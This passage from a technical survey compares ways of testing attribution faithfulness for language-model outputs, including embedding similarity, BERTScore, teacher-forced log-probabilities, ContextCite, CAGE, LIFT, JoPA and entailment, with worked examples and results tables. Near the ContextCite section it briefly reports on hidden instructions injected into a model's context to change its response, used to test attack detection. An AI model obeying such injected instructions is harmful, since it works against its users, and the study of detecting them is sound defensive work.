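Both effects matter for a perturbation curve. When the prompt is mostly ellipses, the model may write one line asking for clarification, then a full paragraph as the evaluator restores more words. Part of the rise in similarity could then come from the growing length. Evaluators could adapt a control from Liu and Shu, who replaced every comment with a randomly chosen one of about the same length and found that the replacements reproduced 81 percent of the difference under study. In a faithfulness test, the evaluator would replace each perturbed response with an equally long response to an unrelated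 prompt. If the curve still rises, the cause is length rather than the words in the explanation.

### Unrelated texts do not score zero

The cosine similarity between two unrelated texts is usually well above 0, and how far above depends on the encoder. In Liu and Shu's forum data, random pairs of comments averaged 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa. A similarity of 0.81 is therefore high for mpnet but below the average for random pairs with DeBERTa.

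Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, a metric for comparing generated sentences with reference sentences, met the same problem and corrected it with a linear rescaling:

$$\hat s = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $s$ is the raw similarity and $b$ is the floor, the average similarity of unrelated texts. They estimated $b$ from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and model. The formula maps the floor to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. In the earlier example about vegetarian dinners, keeping the top two words gave a similarity of 0.81. This becomes 0.71/0.90 = 0.79 with a floor of 0.10, and 0.21/0.40 = 0.53 with a floor of 0.60.

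A simple model of the embeddings shows when this correction is exact. Suppose every vector consists of a component that all texts share and a component $z$ specific to the text. If the shared component accounts for a fraction $b$ of the vector's squared length and $z$ is at right angles to it, then

$$\cos(u,v) = b + (1-b)\cos(z_u, z_v)$$

and the rescaled value is the cosine between the specific components. Real embeddings fit this only roughly. With DeBERTa, random pairs of comments under 15 words had an average cosine of 0.879, and pairs over 120 words 0.970. A floor estimated from short sentences would be too low for paragraphs.

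Rescaling makes scores from different encoders easier to compare, but it can't improve an encoder. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it leaves rankings unchanged. It also enlarges noise by the same factor as real differences. In the vegetarian example, the gain over random words is 0.81 − 0.55 = 0.26. Rescaling raises it to 0.29 with a floor of 0.10 and to 0.65 with a floor of 0.60.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as unrelated. Responses to different versions of one prompt usually share a topic, so their similarity rarely drops close to that of random web texts. For a perturbation curve, the response to a prompt made up entirely of ellipses may be a better reference point, because it shows how similar a response is to the original when the model gets no information about the request.

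A more drastic correction is to subtract the average of all embeddings from each one before computing the cosine. Liu and Shu warn against doing this routinely. With DeBERTa, the average similarity after subtraction fell from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40, then rose to 0.321 at 150. They also show that rescaling the vectors to length 1 after the subtraction can reverse the direction of a real effect. Unlike linear rescaling, subtracting the average can change which of two attributions looks better.

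A high similarity score may be weak evidence that two texts match, even when the encoder seems to behave well. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in a text and compared the result with the original. With 75 percent of the tokens replaced, the cosine similarity was still 0.95, while measures based on shared words fell to 0.26. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that embeddings degrade gracefully. This is worrying for a faithfulness test, because a response that had lost three quarters of its words would appear almost unchanged.

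### Comparing sentences, tokens and words

If one vector for a whole response hides small changes, the evaluator can compare smaller pieces. The biography experiment in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* did this by finding the best match for the target sentence $y_T$ among the sentences $\tilde y_i$ of the new response:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{cosine}} = \max_{i}\ \cos\big(e(\tilde y_i),\, e(y_T)\big)$$

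The sentence encoder $e$ is mpnet here. To compare entire responses, the evaluator can find the best match for each sentence of the original and average the results.

BERTScore does this with tokens. An encoder such as BERT computes a vector for each token that also depends on the words around it. Let $x_i$ be the token vectors of the original response and $\hat x_j$ those of the perturbed one, all scaled to length 1. Then

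$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i}\max_{\hat x_j} x_i^{\top}\hat x_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_{\hat x_j}\max_{x_i} x_i^{\top}\hat x_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $|x|$ and $|\hat x|$ are the numbers of tokens. Recall, $R$, falls if something in the original has no counterpart in the new response. Precision, $P$, falls if the new response adds something. The metric can also give rare words more weight than common ones. Zhang and colleagues validated it on machine translations and image captions, which are much shorter than a typical chat response.

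gSMILE, an attribution method by Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, compares responses by the cost of turning one into the other. Each word of the original response starts with an equal share of the total weight, and the aim is to move this weight to the words of the new response as cheaply as possible:

$$W = \min_{F \ge 0}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,d(i,j), \qquad \sum_j F_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = q_j$$

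$F_{ij}$ is the weight moved from word $i$ to word $j$, $d(i,j)$ is the distance between their embeddings, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are each word's share of the weight in its own response. The distance between identical responses is 0.

#### A three-sentence response

Suppose the original response is "Soak the kidney beans overnight. Boil them hard for ten minutes. Then simmer them until soft." For simplicity, the table applies all the methods to whole sentences and computes the single vector as the average of the sentence vectors. The cosines are invented: 0.7 between the replacement in the first row and the sentence it replaces, and 0.5 between any other two different sentences.

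| Change in the new response | Single vector | Best match for original sentences | Best match for new sentences | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rinse them under cold water" replaces the boiling step | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| The boiling step is missing | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A fourth sentence says that boiling is optional | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| The first sentence appears three times | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
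| The sentences are in reverse order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The single vector gives the first four changes almost the same score. The best matches distinguish a replacement from an omission or an addition, and the individual values show which sentence was affected. In the first row, the average of 0.90 comes from values of 1, 0.7 and 1, and the 0.7 shows that the boiling step changed.

If the evaluator only looks for a match for each original sentence, added sentences don't affect the score. The added advice that boiling is optional contradicts the second sentence, but that sentence is still there and gets a perfect match. A test with one target sentence has the same flaw, so it can count a claim as preserved even when the new response later withdraws it. Matching in both directions solves this problem, but it still misses the repetitions in the fourth row because one sentence can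 match any number of others. The transport distance detects them because the repeated sentence has too much weight.

Reversing the order changes the recipe but none of the scores in the table. Real encoders process a whole response together, so a single embedding could reflect the new order. BERTScore could too, because its token vectors depend on the surrounding text. gSMILE's distance would remain at zero because it treats a response as an unordered collection of words.

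Token matching can show which word changed, but averaging the matches also dilutes the change. If "ten minutes" becomes "two minutes" in the sixteen-word response, only one word differs. If "ten" matches "two" with a cosine of 0.9 and every other word matches perfectly, recall is 0.994. Listing the worst-matched tokens would be more informative than averaging the scores of all tokens.

#### Costs of the finer comparisons

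Taking the best match favours longer responses, because more sentences mean more chances of a high similarity. Suppose the similarities between a target and unrelated sentences are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of three similarities then averages about 0.28, and the highest of fifteen about 0.37. An attribution that leads to longer perturbed responses would therefore score higher on sufficiency even if no relevant content remained.

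Hou and colleagues encountered an extreme version of this bias when they tried to match sentences in a language model's answers with their source, either a web page or the user's prompt. A web page had thousands of sentences and the prompt two or three, so the best match was often on the web page by chance. Comparing each answer sentence with every source sentence identified the right kind of source 49.7 percent of the time. First choosing the best-matching passage from each document and then comparing only those passages raised this to 72.5 percent. In a separate test, the passages had a higher cosine than whole documents for 84.5 percent of the sentences, which shows that irrelevant text dilutes an embedding. That test covered only 71 sentences from answers to Chinese questions, and the web pages contained menus and other clutter that responses usually don't have.

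gSMILE has a different weakness. Dehghani and colleagues define its distance between the probability distributions over possible outputs, but compute it from generated texts. With one text per prompt, it can't separate the effect of a perturbation from the randomness of sampling any better than a cosine can. They also use "faithfulness" for the correlation between a model's attribution scores and its published benchmark accuracy, which doesn't test whether the highlighted words influenced the response.

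All these comparisons depend on the encoder's vectors. If an encoder gives "Do not boil them" a cosine of 0.95 with "Boil them", the best match for the boiling step is 0.95, and the transport distance for the whole response is only 0.11. In the table, replacing that step with advice to rinse the beans gave a distance of 0.26, although neither new response tells the reader to boil the beans.

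## Scoring the probability of the original response

An evaluator who doesn't trust sentence encoders can instead measure how much less probable the original response becomes when the prompt is perturbed. The evaluator feeds the model the perturbed prompt followed by the original response, rather than having it generate a new one, so there is no second text to compare. This use of teacher forcing is the main alternative to comparing embeddings.

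### From one label to a hundred tokens

To score a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the evaluator places it after the prompt $x$ and reads off the probability the model gives each token. The evaluator then does the same with the perturbed prompt $\tilde x$ and averages the differences in log-probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

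Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token whose log-probability drops by 1 nat becomes about 2.7 times less probable, and one whose log-probability drops by 5 nats becomes about 148 times less probable. The model can process the entire response in one pass because all the tokens are already known, so scoring a response is much faster than generating one.

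For a one-token response, $T = 1$ and the formula becomes

$$\Delta = \log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_1 \mid \tilde x)$$

This score is the comprehensiveness measure of DeYoung and colleagues, computed with log probabilities. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 in the film review example becomes a loss of 0.94 nats. Both versions rank the perturbations of a single input the same way. They can disagree across inputs, because logarithms magnify changes in small probabilities. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a loss of 4.6 nats, although the model would hardly ever write that token in either case.

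### Sums, averages and selected tokens

Suppose a user asks, "Where was the composer Clara Schumann born, and what did she play?" The model writes 100 tokens that call her "she" throughout, and only two of them, "Leipzig" and "piano", depend on her name. When the evaluator removes the name from the question, the log-probability of each of these two tokens falls by 5 nats and the others don't change. The sum of the log-probabilities falls by 10 nats, which makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, but the average per token falls by only 0.10 nats.

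A different perturbation could produce the same totals. If the evaluator scrambles the question's grammar and every token loses 0.1 nats, the total is again 10.

| Perturbation | Sum | Average | Average over "Leipzig" and "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the name | 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Scramble the grammar | 10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Within one response, the sum and the average rank attributions in the same order, since they differ only by the factor $T$. The choice matters when the evaluator combines results from many responses. A loss of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens and 20 over 400, so a sum lets long responses dominate. An average can make a large effect in a long response look small. If the answer about Schumann ran to 400 tokens, removing her name would lower the average by only 0.025.

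The sum does have a precise meaning if the evaluator samples the response instead of decoding greedily. Its expected value is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distributions of responses to the two prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

The evaluator can therefore estimate how far the perturbation moves the whole distribution without generating anything from the perturbed prompt. This doesn't work with a greedy response, which is always the same text. The equality also no longer holds if the evaluator divides by length and responses differ in length.

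Scoring only selected tokens separates the two perturbations in the table. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for this level of detail because users often want to check one number, year or name, and a sentence may contain several. In their example, a recommendation for a drug mentions both "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity", and a single source sentence may support only one of them. Their method finds sources by nearest-neighbour search instead of deletion, but the argument also applies to choosing tokens in a deletion test. The evaluator should choose the tokens before seeing the results, because picking those that lost the most probability would make almost any attribution look comprehensive. Zhao and Shan's soft metrics avoid the choice by scoring every fifth token, but they may skip the token that matters.

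### ContextCite's two tests

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find the sentences in a document that led a model to write a particular statement. They score each sentence of the response separately, with the earlier part of the response in place, and average the results over sentences. For a response or statement $R$, a question $Q$ and a context $C$, their first test is the top-$k$ log-probability drop:

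$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k,\ Q)$$

It is a comprehensiveness test that removes the $k$ highest-scoring context sentences and sums over tokens. It does not measure whether the attribution scores of the remaining sentences are correct.

The second test covers all the scores. The evaluator draws random selections $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of context sentences and measures the probability $f(v_i)$ of the original response with each selection. The attribution's prediction $\hat f(v_i)$ is the sum of the scores of the sentences in the selection. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the two:

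$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1), \dots, \hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

Suppose an attribution gives three context sentences, A, B and C, scores of 4, 1 and 0.5.

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The attribution predicts the order correctly except for the first two rows, and the LDS is 0.8. The LDS uses only ranks, so a single huge loss can't dominate it the way it can dominate the top-$k$ drop.

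ContextCite computes its attributions from removals of this kind. It randomly keeps or drops each context sentence, typically over 32 runs, and records the probability of the response in each run. It then fits a linear model, called a surrogate, that predicts the log-odds of the response from the sentences present, and uses the model's weights as attribution scores. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. This works because usually only a few sentences matter, and in one example 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

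Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They removed the top one, three and five sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both tests, though they give the scores only as plots. Attention weights came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3. Another alternative ranked context sentences by the cosine between their embeddings and that of the statement, though a sentence can resemble a statement without having led the model to write it. This method also did no better than ContextCite.

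Removing each sentence in turn and measuring the drop gives the best possible result for $k = 1$, because the test measures the same drop. This takes a lot of compute, since the contexts in one of the datasets average 166 sentences.

The LDS has the same circularity as ConceptX and similarity fidelity. ContextCite learns from random removals scored by the probability of the response, and the LDS tests it on random removals scored in the same way. A high LDS shows that the linear model fits, but not that this probability is the right thing to measure. In a separate, more independent experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context to change the model's response and, when this worked, checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden text first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 percent of attacks of one type and 85 percent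 of another, with about 20 attacks of each type.

The linear model can fail when several sentences contain the same information, as with "superb" and "magnificent" in the film review. A user can detect this by computing the LDS on a few removals that were not used to fit the model. ContextCite's LDS was also lower when it scored individual words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this could be because words depend on each other more strongly, or because a statement relies on more of them. Good results for sentences may therefore not carry over to word-level attributions like those of ConceptX.

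### Averaging over every possible replacement

The result of a forced test still depends on how the evaluator alters the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing one replacement for a token by averaging over the whole vocabulary. The score of the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} B(w)\, p(y \mid x_{\mu \to w})}$$

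where $x_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at that position and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, while $B(w)$ has to take account of the words after the gap as well. Bayes' rule solves this. The evaluator multiplies the probability of $w$ after the preceding words by the probability of the remaining prompt after $w$, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

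Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and the response "Paris", and suppose only three countries are possible.

| Country | $B(w)$ | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Italy | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Spain | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is 0.188, so "France" scores $\log(0.90/0.188) = 1.57$ nats.

Because the average includes the original token, the score can't exceed $-\log B$ for that token, here 1.61 nats. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 95 percent certain, its score is at most about 0.05 nats, however much the response depends on it. "York" in a prompt about New York might therefore score almost zero. $A_\mu$ measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. A token that scores near zero can still change the response if the evaluator replaces it with something unexpected.

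Shilpika and colleagues computed the scores for eight small models, from 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. A negative score means the response would have been more probable with other tokens in that position. In one case, a prompt introduced some text with the word "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score because the response was more probable with the ending of "Sentence" in its place. When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

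They also compared their method with five others on six of the models, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the normalised deletion curve of Edin and colleagues, and a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of random changes. Their method was better or close in most cases. The comparison used seven prompts, which are too few to establish a ranking. The tests also share an assumption with the method, because both hold the response fixed.

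The method also requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs a million passes. Shilpika and colleagues propose that future work use only the most probable replacements.

### Small shifts, rewordings and access

Reading the model's probabilities fixes the errors that greedy decoding caused in two earlier examples. Deleting "I'm a beginner" did not change the greedy recommendation of watercolours, but the forced score shows a loss of 0.55 nats. Deleting "please" reversed the advice about repotting a plant, but the forced score shows a loss of only 0.04 nats.

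At this scale, numerical noise is noticeable. Rounding error alone accounts for 0.06 nats in the example from Yuan and colleagues. Shilpika and colleagues report that log-probabilities can vary between runs on a GPU even when the generated text is the same. They fix the software settings to prevent this, which slows the computation. An evaluator who can't do the same should score the unaltered prompt several times to see how much the result varies.

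A forced score also registers reversals that an encoder might miss, but it doesn't distinguish them from harmless rewordings. Suppose the original response begins "Boil them hard", and after the perturbation the model is more likely to write "Do not boil them". If the probability of "Boil" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the log probability of that token falls by 2.2 nats. The drop is the same if the model becomes more likely to write "Doors open at 9 a.m." than "The museum opens at nine", and the probability of "The" falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

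Scoring only selected tokens helps with rewording when a few tokens carry the important content. Given the words "The museum opens at" from the original response, the model may still assign "nine" a probability of 0.95, and scoring that token alone would show that the information was preserved. This method helps less when the important content is an argument or a tone that runs through the whole response.

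To compute a forced score, an evaluator needs the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies. This isn't possible with a commercial model that returns only text, or with a service that returns probabilities only for newly generated tokens.

### What the forced text gives away

Suppose the answer about Clara Schumann had opened with her full name instead of "she". Removing the name from the question would make it much less probable where it first appears in the response, perhaps lowering its log-probability by 9 nats. "Leipzig" and "piano" would still be probable because they come after her name. The total log-probability of the response would therefore fall sharply, but an evaluator who scored only those two facts would wrongly conclude that the name in the question didn't matter.

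Teacher forcing gives the correct probability of a whole response, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities, each given the preceding text. The score of one part of the response is misleading, however, if the evaluator treats it as the prompt's entire influence on that part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of ContextCite. If a context gives a birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the context but may find no source for the second, which follows from the first.

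*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tries to recover this indirect influence. Its method, CAGE, measures how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. It sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence sum to 1. It then traces the influence back through the earlier sentences to the prompt.

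For example, suppose "He is 34 years old" gets 0.8 of its influence from "He was born in 1990", 0.1 from the context sentence with the birth year and 0.1 from another context sentence. "He was born in 1990" in turn gets 0.9 from the sentence with the birth year and 0.1 from the other. Direct influence gives both context sentences an equal score of 0.1. With the indirect part, the sentence with the birth year gets

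$$0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

and the other gets $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

The deletion tests, which track the probability of the original output, compared CAGE with attributions that count only direct influence, using five underlying methods. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on two 8-billion-parameter models with long questions and lists of facts, by 11 percent on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems, by 16 percent on average. With Llama 3 8B on the mathematics problems, the area under the curve for one method fell from 0.285 to 0.221, where lower is better, but with Qwen 3 8B on the lists of facts, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184 for another method.

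The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of up to 40 percent, comes from counting how many sentences of each mathematics problem received a roughly equal share of the attribution, not from these deletion tests. This measure assumes that the model relied on all the sentences about equally.

The size of CAGE's lead may also depend on whether the test scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. If it scores both, removing a prompt sentence that the reasoning relied on directly lowers the probability. If it scores only the answer, with the original reasoning left in place, removing the same sentence may hardly change the probability, even though the model could not have reached the answer without that sentence.

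### Forced and regenerated continuations

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference forcing makes. They changed the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, not the prompt. They replaced one step with an irrelevant fact and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell, both with the later steps left as they were (forced) and with new ones written by the model (regenerated).

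Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens and sells 8 pens. The model writes "5 × 12 = 60", then "60 − 8 = 52", and answers 52. If the evaluator replaces the first step with "7 × 9 = 63" and keeps the second, the model can still copy 52 from the second step. If the model instead has to write the second step itself, it may write "63 − 8 = 55".

The experiment used three models, each in a baseline version and a version that Swaroop and colleagues had trained to rely more on its reasoning. Testing each version on three datasets gives 18 comparisons. In 15 of these, the loss was larger with regenerated steps. The table shows four of the comparisons.

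| Model | Dataset | Loss with regenerated steps | Loss with forced steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained version | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, baseline | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, baseline | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7B, baseline | SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1.04 | 2.05 |

Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, but the difference in the first row is not. Forcing hid about four fifths of the effect there. Mistral's results on SVAMP go the other way in both versions of the model. This may be because a model that writes its own continuation can ignore the irrelevant fact and redo a short calculation, while a forced model cannot recover. Forcing may therefore overstate a step's influence as well as understate it.

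The problem is probably smaller when an evaluator perturbs the prompt and scores the whole response, since the first token that depends on the removed words still becomes less probable. It should be greatest when the evaluator scores only a late part of the response, such as a final recommendation after a long discussion. The regenerated version of the LIFT test suggests a compromise for such cases. The evaluator can let the model write a new discussion from the perturbed prompt, then append the original recommendation and measure its probability. This requires generating new text and access to probabilities, but it needs no encoder, and the old discussion is no longer in the model's context.

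## Word overlap, entailment and judge models

An evaluator who has only the text of two responses can compare them without embeddings in at least three ways. Word overlap counts the words the responses share. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from the other. A judge model is a language model that answers a question about the pair. These methods use different criteria for whether two responses are the same, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same attribution.

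### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on how many of the new response's word sequences also occur in the original. The usual version does this for sequences of one to four words and combines the results:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the new response that have a match in the original. Each sequence in the original can match only as often as it occurs there, so repeating "the" more often than the original does can't raise the score. The factor $B$ is below 1 if the new response is shorter than the original, which prevents a short fragment of the original from getting a perfect score.

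ROUGE-L, which comes from work on summaries, uses the longest series of words that appears in both responses in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has $L$ words, the original $n$ words and the new response $n'$ words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{n + n'}$$

This combines recall, $L/n$, and precision, $L/n'$, in the same way as BERTScore.

"The museum opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." share only the word "at", so ROUGE-L is 0.2 and BLEU is 0. An evaluator who used either score would conclude that the perturbation had changed almost everything, although both sentences give the same opening time.

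Word overlap requires no second model, and anyone with the two texts can reproduce the score exactly. A changed name or number always lowers the score, but only slightly in a long response. For example, changing one word in a hundred lowers ROUGE-L from 1 to 0.99.

### JoPA and its five measures

*XPROMPT*, by Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), was an early paper to report word overlap, embedding similarity and probability side by side. They later published their attribution method as *JoPA* (2025), short for joint prompt attribution. The numbers below come from the 2024 version.

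JoPA looks for a set of prompt tokens that matter together. Take the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient." Removing only "doctor" changes little because the model can guess it from "patient", and the reverse is also true. A method that removes one token at a time would therefore underrate both. JoPA instead fixes the number of tokens $k$ and searches for the mask $m$ that lowers the probability of the original response $y$ the most:

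$$\max_{m}\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid m \odot x), \qquad \text{with exactly } k \text{ tokens masked}$$

The search works as follows:

1. Compute once how sensitive this difference is to each token, using gradients.
2. Mask the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring large gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable, and repeat from step 3.

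This took about 15 seconds per prompt with LLaMA-2. Captum, a software library that removes tokens one at a time, took 20 to 30 minutes.

Chang and colleagues tested the attributions by masking three tokens per prompt, using about 110 prompts each from datasets of Alpaca instructions, news articles and mental health counselling conversations. They compared the new response with the original by BLEU, ROUGE-L and the cosine between Sentence-BERT embeddings. They also computed the ratio of the original response's probability after masking to its probability before, and a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after masking. The baselines were Captum, random tokens and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 7B. A faithful attribution should get a high divergence and low values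 on the other measures.

| Prompts | Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine | Probability ratio | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Random | 0.601 | 0.522 | 0.825 | 0.842 | 0.134 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.541 | 0.424 | 0.725 | 0.726 | 0.242 |
| | Captum | 0.515 | 0.409 | 0.680 | 0.602 | 0.417 |
| | JoPA | 0.482 | 0.379 | 0.642 | 0.549 | 0.504 |
| News | Random | 0.794 | 0.741 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.037 |
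| | Captum | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.069 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.149 |
| | JoPA | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.841 | 0.604 | 0.394 |
| Counselling | Random | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.787 | 0.958 | 0.023 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.646 | 0.498 | 0.687 | 0.836 | 0.117 |
| | Captum | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.663 | 0.760 | 0.189 |
| | JoPA | 0.575 | 0.403 | 0.602 | 0.710 | 0.238 |

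All five measures rank the four methods in the same order on each dataset, and they also agree in the three tests with another model, Vicuna 7B. An evaluator who only wanted to know which of these methods was best could have used any of the five measures.

The size of JoPA's lead depends on the measure. On the news articles, JoPA's advantage over random masking is 2.7 times that of Integrated Gradients by the probability ratio, but 1.4 times by cosine. JoPA searches for the tokens that reduce the probability of the original response, so a test that measures this probability favours it. The text comparisons are more independent of the search, and JoPA still comes first on them, though sometimes barely. With Vicuna on the news articles, the cosine was 0.772 for JoPA and 0.775 for Captum, a difference too small to establish with 110 prompts.

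The measures also differ on which responses changed most. With both models, the counselling responses changed the most by cosine and the least by the probability ratio after JoPA's masking. The results for masking random tokens show the same mismatch. Chang and colleagues cite the probability ratio of 0.958 as evidence that this masking doesn't significantly alter the output, yet the new responses had a BLEU of only 0.723 and a cosine of 0.787 with the originals. Near-ties early in the responses, or random sampling, would explain this.

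### Entailment runs in two directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and scores three possibilities: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (called neutral). Developers train these models on human-labelled pairs, including many contradictions, so the training targets a distinction that sentence encoders often miss.

Entailment depends on the order of the texts. Suppose the original response is "Take this tablet twice a day with food" and the new one is "Take this tablet with food". The new response follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the new response, which leaves out how often to take the tablet. To check whether the original content survived, an evaluator should use the new response as the premise. Using the original as the premise shows whether the new response added anything. If each text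 follows from the other, they make the same claims, even if the wording differs.

With long responses, the evaluator also has to choose how much text to test as one hypothesis. If the hypothesis is a whole paragraph, one lost claim is enough for entailment to fail, so a response that lost one claim gets the same score as a response that lost ten. Testing each original sentence separately avoids this.

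### One set of attributions, three scores

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* scores the same attributions by entailment, by the cosine similarity of the best-matching sentence and by log-likelihood. The rankings differ depending on the measure.

The paper's attribution method, ESCI, needs only the text of a model's prompts and responses. It first trains a surrogate, a smaller network that gives each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy, which should be low for pairs the language model produced and high for mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Its training rewards low energy between the selected sentences and the target sentence of the response, rewards high energy between the remaining prompt sentences and the target, and penalises selecting many sentences. ESCI requires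 about 20,000 responses from the language model for training and none afterwards. The text-only version of LIME requires about 1,000 for every prompt, so ESCI requires fewer responses in total after about 20 prompts.

The scores come from the biography experiment, in which the models were told to use only the listed facts. In the paper, generative sufficiency is the target sentence's score with only the selected facts, generative comprehensiveness is its score without those facts, and the faithfulness gap is the difference between the two.

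The entailment score uses the new biography as the premise and the target sentence as the hypothesis. With $z_{\text{ent}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$ as the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction,

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

The log-likelihood score doesn't use the new biography. It is the log-probability $\mathcal{L}$ of the target sentence under teacher forcing, rescaled so that 0 is its value with no facts in the prompt and 1 its value with all of them:

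$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{logprob}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x') - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}{\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}$$

If the sentence has a log-probability of −60 with no facts, −20 with all of them and −30 with the selected ones, the score is 30/40 = 0.75. The experimenters cut scores off at 0 and 1.

The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness in brackets. Besides LIME and ESCI, it includes four language models asked to rate the importance of each fact. String matching picks the facts whose wording is closest to the target sentence.

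| Method | Entailment | Best-match cosine | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 (0.659, 0.529) | 0.301 (0.685, 0.385) | 0.421 (0.830, 0.409) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.120 (0.625, 0.505) | 0.033 (0.491, 0.458) | 0.145 (0.665, 0.520) |
| ESCI | 0.108 (0.620, 0.512) | 0.023 (0.486, 0.463) | 0.124 (0.658, 0.534) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 (0.506, 0.422) | −0.015 (0.514, 0.529) | −0.056 (0.471, 0.527) |
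| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.066 (0.523, 0.457) | −0.099 (0.460, 0.560) | −0.147 (0.436, 0.583) |
| String matching | 0.060 (0.602, 0.542) | 0.240 (0.597, 0.357) | 0.725 (0.922, 0.197) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 (0.542, 0.492) | −0.010 (0.503, 0.513) | −0.064 (0.510, 0.574) |
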